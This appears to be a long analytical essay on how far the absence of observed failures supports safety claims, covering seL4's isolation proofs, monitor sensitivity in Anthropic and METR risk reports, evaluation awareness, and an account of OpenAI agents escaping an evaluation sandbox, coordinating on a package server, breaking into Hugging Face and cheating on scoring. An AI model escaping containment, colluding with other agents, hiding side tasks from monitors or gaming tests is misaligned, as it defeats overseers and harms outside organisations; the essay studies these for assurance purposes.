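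This estimate is correct only if the second inspector is no more likely to find a fault that the first found than one that the first missed. In practice, some faults are easier for everyone to find, just as some inputs caused independently written programs to fail together. Suppose a document contains 50 easy faults, which each inspector finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each inspector finds about 50 faults, and about 41 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The inspectors have found 59 different faults, so only two seem to remain, but there are actually 41 left. The overlap is large because both inspectors found mainly the easy faults, though it looks like evidence that both searches were thorough.

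Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on eight requirements documents that professional inspectors at NASA had checked for defects. The estimates were typically too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the best version for three inspectors was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, versions that allow for some defects being harder to find had a typical error of 5% to 16%. The true errors may be larger, because the count of known defects in some documents included only those exposed by later development and would miss any still hidden.

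Another limitation of capture–recapture is that it gives no estimate when both searches find nothing, because n1, n2 and m are all zero. Finding nothing could mean that there were no cases or that both searches missed every one. Investigators must therefore measure the searches' sensitivity on things they do find, such as planted cases or milder incidents, and then judge whether a serious failure would have been as easy to detect.

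## What the seL4 kernel's proof of isolation establishes

When a search finds no failure, the probability that none occurred depends partly on how probable that was before the search, and a structural argument can raise that earlier probability. For isolation between programs, the strongest structural argument is probably the set of mathematical proofs about seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It allocates memory and processor time to programs and controls which of them can communicate. If the kernel has no faults and is configured correctly, no program should be able to reach another's data without permission.

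seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that it contains only the most basic mechanisms and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it, a token that programs cannot forge. According to the project's introduction to seL4, the kernel can also run a complete copy of Linux with its applications. An operator could therefore put an AI agent and its tools inside such a copy and rely on seL4 to separate it from everything else on the machine.

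### What the proofs cover

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4 is functionally correct, meaning that from any starting state, and for any sequence of events, its C code can reach only states that its specification allows. The proof took about 25 person-years. But functional correctness does not by itself establish isolation, because code that follows its specification can still leak information if the specification permits it.

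*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) presents a later proof about information flow. The proof divides the programs into partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. In simplified form, the theorem states that if two states of the system look the same to a partition and to every partition that may send it information, they will still look the same to that partition after the next step. Applying the theorem to each step in turn shows that information can travel only along the routes in the policy. An earlier proof had shown that programs can change only what their capabilities authorise.

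Murray and colleagues assume that all software outside the kernel is malicious, knows the system's entire code and configuration, works together and can run any sequence of instructions. This assumption suits AI agents, since the agents in OpenAI's incident shared their discoveries. Murray and colleagues proved the theorem for the specification and used the 2009 result to extend it to the 8,830 lines of C code. The work took about 51 person-months, far less than the original proof.

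### What a proof adds to testing

The proofs cover every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that testers try. The proofs therefore don't depend on an operational profile, and they hold even for inputs that are rare or chosen by an attacker.

Proving a theorem can also expose problems that nobody thought to test for. Murray and colleagues found that the way seL4 deletes objects could have leaked information from one partition to another, a possibility that people who had worked on the kernel for years had never explicitly considered. To prevent this, they added a condition on how operators configure the system, and then had to prove that the condition was sufficient.

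A computer checked every step of the proof using a small, trusted core of code. Murray and colleagues consider errors in the proof "a non-issue in practice".

The record since 2009 supports this. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines. In that time, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, and in unverified configurations such as the one for multiple processor cores. These defects make the clean record more informative because they show that testing and use could expose faults. They indicate that ability only roughly, since any faults left in the verified code might be harder to find.

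The project also cites outside evidence from compilers, which translate source code into machine code. Researchers tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, for about six years of processor time. They found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

### The premises

Murray and colleagues give three reasons published security proofs have failed: the proof was invalid, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the proved property was weaker than people thought. Machine checking largely removes the first, so an assessor should concentrate on the other two.

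seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main premises. The hardware must behave as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, must be correct. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and these must be absent or well behaved, because they could overwrite the kernel. The 2013 proof also assumed a correct compiler, but on some types of processor the project has since removed this premise by verifying the compiler's output.

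The configuration must also be correct. When seL4 starts, one initial program holds all the authority. It has to give each partition the right capabilities and then remove itself, and the information-flow theorem applies only from that point. If the configuration gives an agent's partition a route to the internet, the agent can use it without violating the theorem. An open connection like the one in Anthropic's misconfigured test environments would have been possible under seL4 too.

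The proofs do not rule out timing channels. Programs that share a processor can affect how long each other's operations take, so one program may be able to learn about another by measuring those times. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully eliminate such channels on ordinary modern hardware, only reduce how much information they carry.

The proof that data stays secret assumes there are no timing channels, but the proof that data is protected from unauthorised changes does not. An agent that only reads secret data has not yet changed anything outside its boundary, but the data might include a password that lets it do so. A failure-free record provides little reassurance that no data leaked through timing, because ordinary logs would probably not show such a leak.

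### When a hardware premise failed

In 2018, researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, many processors start work before they know whether they will need it, then discard the results they don't need. On the affected processors, the discarded work left measurable traces that could reveal data a program was not allowed to read. Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* (2018), a response from the research group behind seL4, explains that the flaws affected almost all x86 processors (the type in most PCs and servers) made over the previous two decades. Spectre also affected some ARM processors.

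seL4 was vulnerable, as were Linux, Windows and other major operating systems. The proofs were still logically valid, and their authors had always excluded timing channels. But anyone who had relied on seL4 to keep data secret on an affected processor had been relying on a false premise, possibly for years, without any failure to warn them.

The developers responded to Meltdown by separating the kernel's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs. Version 9.0.0 of seL4 (2018), released in April, included this change and a defence of the kernel against Spectre on x86. The Meltdown fix made the system slower. For one variant of Spectre, the kernel could not protect programs from each other, so developers had to change the programs themselves. Trustworthy Systems argued that operating systems could not be made secure against timing channels until manufacturers specified how their processors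 behave over time.

A more general remedy is still incomplete. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Protection* that operating systems should prevent timing channels just as they protect memory. Their method divides some of the processor's fast memory among the partitions. When the processor switches between partitions, the kernel clears other traces of earlier work and makes the switch take a fixed time. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that developers have implemented this in seL4 and tested it on ARM and x86 processors, but have not finished proving that it works. Their original plan for the proof would have broken existing proofs in more than 685 places.

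### From premises to a probability

A valid proof guarantees isolation if all its premises are true. If any premise is false, isolation may still hold, perhaps because no agent finds the flaw, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it. The proof alone can therefore justify no more confidence in isolation than the probability that all its premises are true.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the hardware matches the model, 95% sure that the configuration is correct and 98% sure that there is no usable timing channel. If the three premises are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

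0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.922, or about 92%.

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the configuration. If inspection reduced that doubt from 5% to 1%, overall confidence would rise to 96%, whereas a better proof would add almost nothing. On some processors, seL4 has a verified program that sets up the system from a written description. An operator can then check the description instead of the running system, although the description could still be wrong.

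Now suppose the premises share a cause. There is a 1% chance that someone has moved the system to a type of machine that nobody analysed, which would make all three premises false. This possibility accounts for all of the assessor's 1% doubt about the hardware and for one percentage point of each of the other two doubts. If the remaining doubts are independent, the probability that all three premises hold is

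0.99 × (0.95/0.99) × (0.98/0.99) = 0.940, or 94%.

The shared cause raises the result because the premises now tend to fail together, so there are fewer cases in which at least one is false. No matter how the premises are related, the result must lie between 92% (100% minus the sum of the doubts) and 95% (the probability of the weakest premise). But if the assessor had not considered the move when estimating the three probabilities, the move would add another doubt and reduce the original 92.2% to 91.2%.

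A shared cause is more damaging when an operator relies on a second barrier in case the first fails, as with a reactor's two protection channels. Suppose two such systems each have a 6% chance of at least one false premise. The chance that both have a false premise is about 0.36% if they are independent, but about 1.2%, more than three times as high, if the same move would affect both.

### Ordinary sandboxes

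Most sandboxes rely on mainstream operating systems or hypervisors (programs that run several virtual machines on one computer), for which no comparable proof exists. Murray and colleagues described mainstream operating systems as "riddled with security problems" and noted that researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in hypervisors too.

An argument for an ordinary sandbox therefore needs the same premises about hardware and configuration, as well as the premise that the software enforcing the boundary has no flaw an agent could exploit. Reviews and tests can support this premise, but they cannot cover every input. The premise was false in OpenAI's incident, where the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

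Moving to seL4 would greatly reduce this doubt, but only in a configuration that the proofs cover. The 2013 proof assumes a single processor core and excludes devices that write directly to memory, but modern servers normally have many cores and many such devices. An operator who used seL4 in an unverified configuration would still benefit from its careful design but could not rely on the proofs.

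### Why a premise about the attacker ages

The threat model for seL4 allows an attacker to run any sequence of instructions, so a more capable attacker does not weaken the theorem. An ordinary sandbox often relies on the weaker premise that no agent will find a usable flaw. That premise can become false when a new model arrives, even if nobody has changed the sandbox. Premises about hardware can fail in the same way if the hardware has a flaw that nobody has found yet.

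Suppose there is a 10% chance that a sandbox has a well-hidden flaw. Last year's agents had a 1% chance of finding the flaw if it existed, and this year's have an 80% chance. The probability of an escape was 0.1% last year and is about 8% this year. Last year's clean record lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 9.9%, because those agents would probably have missed it.

A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how quickly such a premise can become outdated. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That network had weak defences and a deliberately planted route for an attacker. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026),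 the network's designers analysed likely threats, put the design through a security review and did not plant a route for an attacker.

In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the numbers as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The institute's chief executive said they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", and a British minister quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

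The reasoning behind the rule of three also works for successes. If a model's chance of success per run were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. Twelve failures in 12 runs would put the 95% upper bound on a model's chance of success at 22%. But this bound would apply only to the model tested, so no number of failures by GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown that the network would resist that model's successors.

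Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the result's limits. The institute disabled the safeguards that normally restrict the models' help with hacking, so the result does not reflect the versions available to the public. The network had automated defences but no security team to watch for attacks and respond to them. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts.

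A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so the result is weaker evidence about breaking into a network from outside. This matters less for containment, because an agent in a sandbox already starts inside the operator's systems. The error shows that an assumption about configuration can be false even for a network that security experts designed and reviewed.

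The institute had switched off internet access, and the models' task was to compromise the simulated network, not to escape from the test, so the result does not give a probability of escape from any particular sandbox. It does weaken any argument for containment that rests mainly on experts having reviewed a design and found no way through. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" on what these models can do, so a sandbox that resisted the same models in a similar test might still fail if they had more time or better tools.

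## How AI risk reports argue from not having seen a failure

AI developers argue that a model will behave well largely from what they looked for and did not find, because they cannot prove it the way seL4's developers proved properties of their kernel. Since 2025, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have published long risk reports that rely on this kind of argument. The reports mainly concern serious harm by misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. One route to harm they cover is escape from the developer's control.

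### Safety cases and their confidence

Risk reports are related to safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby say a safety case must justify a limit on failures, for example no more than one in a million demands. They welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but do not count it as assurance until someone can justify such a limit.

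Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient for "anything more than everyday risks". Engineers usually fill the gap by understanding the design in detail. They think this is infeasible for AI models, whose internal workings develop through training on a limited set of examples. An assessor can either give the model no credit and rely on the systems that guard it, or give it some credit for careful training and testing. Anthropic's reports give credit both to the model's apparent good behaviour and to the monitors that watch it. Those monitors are also AI models, so they are not the simple, well-understood guards that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer.

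A safety case usually makes a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, without stating how confident anyone should be in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 framework to this problem. Its example is an "inability" argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous if people misuse it for cyberattacks. The assessment includes checking that the argument is logically sound and complete, and expressing the degree of belief in its main claim as a probability. According to the paper, developers should be able to use this probability to identify which doubts matter most and when they have done enough assurance work.

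Researchers are still working out how to combine confidence in the parts of an argument. Adding up the doubts about each premise, as in the seL4 example, gives a lower limit on confidence, but few arguments divide neatly into premises. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) cites several earlier approaches, some of which use subjective logic, a method that records both what an assessor believes and how much they do not know.

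Anthropic has not tried to quantify its main conclusions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that staff did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. Its authors also avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had achieved a risk level set in advance, when they were only describing the existing level. Avoiding false precision is reasonable, but a rating such as "very low" is difficult to check against events or combine with other estimates. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggested a partial remedy that needs no numbers, which is to state which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong.

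### Two explanations for seeing nothing

The pilot report concluded in October 2025 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible". It made three general claims: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. It then examined nine routes to harm, including a model copying itself out of the company or running unauthorised copies inside it.

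By April 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely much on the claim that its model was incapable of serious harm. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as possibly capable of every task on the report's list of routes to harm, given enough computation, no monitoring and the chance to try again after failing. The argument therefore rests on two other claims, that the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm and that an attempt is unlikely to succeed. Harm requires both an attempt and a success, much as a failed reactor shutdown requires both protection systems to fail. But as with a sandbox, the two may not be independent, because a model that intended harm could wait until the monitors were weak. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models, and rated each safeguard and other mitigating factor as moderately strong at most.

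The update reports no evidence that Mythos Preview has any coherent misaligned goals, and gives three possible explanations. The model may have no unknown dangerous tendencies, it may have some but have hidden them, or the assessment may not have brought them out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice. Disease surveillance also distinguishes an infection that is absent from one that is present but missed. Anthropic considers the first of the three explanations "significantly more likely", with moderate confidence, but gives no probability for any of them.

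Anthropic tested whether the model could keep a secret, to support the argument that it had not hidden its tendencies. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4 never managed this when the monitor could read its written reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning.

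METR's main objection to the pilot report was that a model might not need to write down its reasoning. A simple misaligned goal, or a suspicion that it is being tested, could influence its behaviour without appearing in the text. Anthropic's results give this objection some support, since Opus 4 completed the side task unnoticed in 17% of runs when it worked without any separate reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, but thought the report might overstate how reliable monitoring was.

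### What the monitors covered

The pilot report's one specific negative statement about real use is that Anthropic's AI monitors did not catch any action that would significantly weaken the company's security or be a meaningful first step towards an unauthorised deployment. What this implies about Opus 4's actions depends on how much of its activity the monitors covered and how likely they were to catch such an action.

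During the first week of internal use, an older Claude model reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 task records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a researcher read about 50 of the most suspicious. After that, for more than 90% of employees, a monitor checked one in ten of the agent's code edits and commands. Each check also included earlier actions in the same task, so the monitor covered more than a tenth of the total. According to the pilot report, experimental agents, which could have greater access than Claude Code, were probably monitored less.

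By April 2026, a monitor read the outputs of nearly all the common types of internal agent, including their written reasoning. A second monitor also read the instructions, for a sample that covered most of those agents' work. But this system covered only a minority of the activity inside sandboxes, and left out most evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Separate monitors covered reinforcement learning, and Anthropic kept logs of most evaluations so that it could search them later.

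The update acknowledged that Anthropic's sandboxes "may sometimes be misconfigured" in ways that would let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape. The incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems came from cybersecurity evaluations, a kind of activity that the main monitoring system mostly left out. The absence of alerts from that system was therefore very weak evidence that no agent had escaped from an evaluation.

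### How often the monitors caught what they saw

Anthropic measured the monitors' sensitivity for the pilot report, but only in small tests. The monitor caught 50% of a set of subtle artificial attacks and 70% of a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute. For both figures, Anthropic set the monitor's threshold so that it mistakenly flagged about 0.1% of ordinary internal activity.

The threshold used in practice appears to have been stricter, since only about ten of roughly 50,000 actions a week (0.02%) scored high enough for a researcher to review them. A stricter threshold misses more attacks, so the share of checked attacks that reached a researcher may have been below 50%. Even at 50%, a monitor that checks one action in ten catches a single harmful action only 5% of the time. If misses are independent, it would take 59 such actions to give a 95% chance of catching at least one.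 This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the monitor's input also included earlier actions. It is consistent, though, with the pilot report's modest claim that its safeguards together would probably detect a model that attempted a large number of suspicious actions.

The tests for Mythos Preview were much more extensive. The monitor that read both instructions and outputs gave these results:

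| Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, with written reasoning | 97% |
| A difficult set of attacks from a benchmark for monitors | 87% |
| Similar attacks after a long stretch of harmless activity | 63% |
| Real internal records of reckless or insecure behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy that a METR tester devised | about 0% |
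| Ordinary internal activity | 1% |

The monitor did worse on the seven real cases than on the artificial ones. This fits the old objection that planted faults are easier to find than real ones, but seven cases are too few to establish it. A monitor with a true sensitivity of only 34% would flag at least five of seven about one time in 20.

A flag from this monitor also had to pass a second stage, which discarded 95% of flags and left about 30 summaries a week for a researcher. Anthropic tested this stage by planting five attack records in a day's activity, and it surfaced four. The company regularly changed the filters without measuring how the changes affected sensitivity. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the system.

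#### Attackers who know the gaps

The near-zero result came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that this monitoring relies significantly on models not knowing its weaknesses. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, the model did not name them. Anthropic therefore treats gaps in coverage as a fixed reduction in sensitivity, as if the monitors missed attacks at random.

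That is fair only if the attacker doesn't already know a strategy that works. If there is a 10% chance that a model knows a strategy that always works, the chance of catching it cannot exceed 90%, however many times it attacks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a reason to think that current models would struggle to work out such a strategy unnoticed. Its researcher fooled or disabled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. A model that has to plan in writing does not have that privacy. This reassurance would no longer hold if a model learned the strategy another way, such as from its training data, which is why Anthropic redacted the details from its public report.

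#### Attacks that happen only once

Anthropic also argues that a model inclined to attack would probably do so more than once, which would give the monitors several chances. Suppose a model attacks independently with probability p on each of n opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1).

If a model attacks with probability p at each of n opportunities, the probability that it attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. Anthropic concludes that even a model that chose its attack rate to maximize the chance of attacking exactly once would have about a 63% chance of either never attacking or attacking at least twice.

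However, more than half of that 63% comes from cases with no attack. Given at least one attack, the chance of a second is about 42%, and lower if the model attacks less often. The argument therefore works well for ruling out frequent attacks, but it gives less support to a claim that no attack occurred, because a single missed attack would make that claim false.

#### Misaligned models planted in an audit

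Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits its behaviour for signs of misalignment. It tests these audits on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. The pilot report cited two such exercises, both successful, as evidence that an audit would detect dangerous goals. Two successes are weak evidence, because an audit that succeeded only 22% of the time would succeed twice in a row one time in 20.

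By April 2026, Anthropic had run four exercises, and the audit failed in the latest one. The planted model put bugs into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit did not reproduce those conditions. Anthropic's monitors did detect the harmful behaviour, so at least in this case, the two kinds of search did not miss the same things.

### Noteworthy absences of evidence

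METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing or approving, and plausibly had a reason to. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

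"Significant scale" serves the same role as the design prevalence in disease surveillance, which is the level of infection that a search can be expected to find. The conclusion therefore does not settle whether a small rogue deployment could go unnoticed. It is also about what agents could do, so it does not rule out that one had already started something small.

To reach its conclusion, METR asked what agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harm and whether safeguards would stop them. Its evidence on the first two questions includes benchmarks, difficult practical tasks, information from the companies and what it calls "noteworthy absences of evidence". For example, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. However, agents had routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks.

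Not having heard of a failure is useful evidence that none happened only if a failure would probably have left evidence that reached the assessor. If the probability of such evidence reaching the assessor is S, hearing nothing multiplies the odds that a failure happened by 1 − S. METR would learn of a failure inside a company only if somebody noticed it, recognised that it was important and told METR. If each of those steps works 70% of the time, S is 34%, and hearing nothing cuts the odds by only about a third.

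METR had unusually good access to the companies, which makes the last step more reliable. The many cases of deception and overreach it collected also show that reports of misbehaviour do reach it. But the agents in these cases were mostly trying to finish a task, and often did little to hide what they were doing. An agent seeking long-term power would have more reason to hide its actions, so S may be lower for the behaviour that METR did not see. METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and its progress report gives no detection rates for them.

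### When a model suspects a test

Even a perfect monitor would give misleading results if the model recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaved better than it would in real use. The rule of three depends on tests matching the operational profile, and they would no longer match.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests, and in real use, it misbehaves at a rate r. Each test then reveals misbehaviour with probability (1 − a) × r. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on r is about

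3 / [n × (1 − a)].

With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3% if the model recognises none of them, 0.32% if it recognises 5%, and 3% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises them all, no number of tests gives a bound. These figures are for the worst case, in which a recognised test is no evidence of how the model behaves in real use. A model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. The tests would also remain representative if the model suspected a test equally often in real use.

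In the pilot report, Opus 4 showed clear written signs of awareness that it was being tested in about 5% of the conversations from an automated audit. This rate hardly affects the bound given by the formula, but it counts only suspicions that the model wrote down. The suspicions were also concentrated in particular tests. Opus 4 usually became suspicious because it doubted that anyone would let an AI model take high-stakes actions. If it recognised every high-stakes test, the tests would provide no evidence about how it behaves when the stakes are high, even though the average rate was only 5%.

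The figure is also for a model from 2025. Anthropic decided that the pilot report did not cover two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly because they were more aware of being evaluated.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on records of real work inside the company. For ordinary use, this avoids the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. But the records are less varied than a test suite and may contain few of the extreme situations in which a rare tendency would appear.

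Anthropic also tried to make the tests more convincing to the model by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising an evaluation. This made Mythos Preview modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, so the ordinary tests had made it look slightly better than it was. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The comparison is useful because it tests the same model with and without most of its ability to recognise an evaluation. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed a situation was real. Anthropic also did not use the technique in its most realistic tests.

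A model can also mistake a real system for part of a simulation and may then do things it would otherwise avoid. Training a model to behave well in apparent tests reduces that danger, but only in situations that resemble the tests.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations "very low" in the pilot report, a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the April update. It raised the rating to "low" in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Webull, an investor news feed, adds that Anthropic had observed models taking misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

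Anthropic already knew about that tendency in April. In the update, it described Mythos Preview recklessly working around obstacles, and judged it possible but unlikely that an extreme case would lead to serious harm. The incidents provided evidence about how often such behaviour has consequences outside a test.

One incident can outweigh a long quiet period. Suppose an assessor gives a 95% chance that serious incidents happen about once a century and a 5% chance that they happen about once a year. A year without an incident lowers the 5% to about 2%, while a year with at least one raises it to about 77%. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" may be a reasonable response to what it saw, but nobody outside the company can tell how large the change was because neither rating has a number.

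The August report also covered the risk that models will automate AI research. Webull reports that Anthropic rated this risk as low but was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in what models could do. If every new model scores close to the maximum on a test, the scores are not evidence that abilities have stopped growing. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

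Readers of these reports also depend on the developer to disclose what it found. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed how much the August report revealed, presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of it. For the pilot report, METR checked part of this by comparing the public version with the unredacted one, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked all its redactions. But such a comparison cannot reveal an incident that the developer never found.

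## What investigators could rule out after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through an unauthorised route on 26 May 2026, but the investigation that revealed how far they had gone did not begin until 19 July. In the nearly eight weeks between, a claim that no agent had escaped OpenAI's research environment would have been false, and the people in charge of incident response had not understood what was happening.

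### The attack

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents escaped the sandbox through previously unknown flaws in the package server, an internal server from which they could install software.

On 8 July, an agent left a request for help on the package server, and others replied. According to METR, which investigated with fellow AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents used the server as a message board and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

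Many agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this raised their scores. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they got it.

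### The signs that OpenAI missed

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

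On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the server out. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They blocked the route they knew about, rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

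People and tools at OpenAI had detected parts of the failure several times, but no one with the authority to act had put the parts together. METR searched its transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though three to six had considered it.

The repair also looked more successful than it was. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, but agents reached the internet again early on 8 July. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, three failures in a row rule out only success rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

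Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI began its investigation on 19 July after an alert from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating that attack, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

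OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face because agents later did something else that set off an alarm. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, since its own investigation turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. But if the agents had attacked an organization that kept poorer records, and had then left OpenAI's systems alone, the containment failure could have stayed hidden for much longer.

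### Would better monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they did not run on these evaluations. The monitors covered none of the attack, so the lack of alerts from them was no evidence that containment had held.

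OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. The calculation is weaker evidence about whether monitoring would catch the next incident. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and monitors usually do better on cases their designers have already studied.

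An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. The alert of 27 June reached responders two weeks before the attack, and they let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rule to require staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change addresses the June mistake more directly than a more sensitive monitor would.

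### How much the outside investigators saw

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice their review covered about a week.

The agreement did not cover the earlier escapes during training or the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not cover whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone else, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. METR's findings therefore provide almost no support for a claim that nothing else happened, and METR did not make one.

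Within that week, the investigators could measure how much of the activity their transcripts covered by checking messages on the board against transcripts of agents that might have written them. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. At the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face, they could match only three to a transcript in that set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the attack activity.

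At 30% coverage, investigators would miss a single event at least 70% of the time, even if they recognised everything they read. OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's name. With about 1,300 transcripts in total, the investigators identified a likely author for 99 of 100 messages. Given one miss in 100, the share of messages from agents outside the set is below 4.7%, at 95% confidence. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

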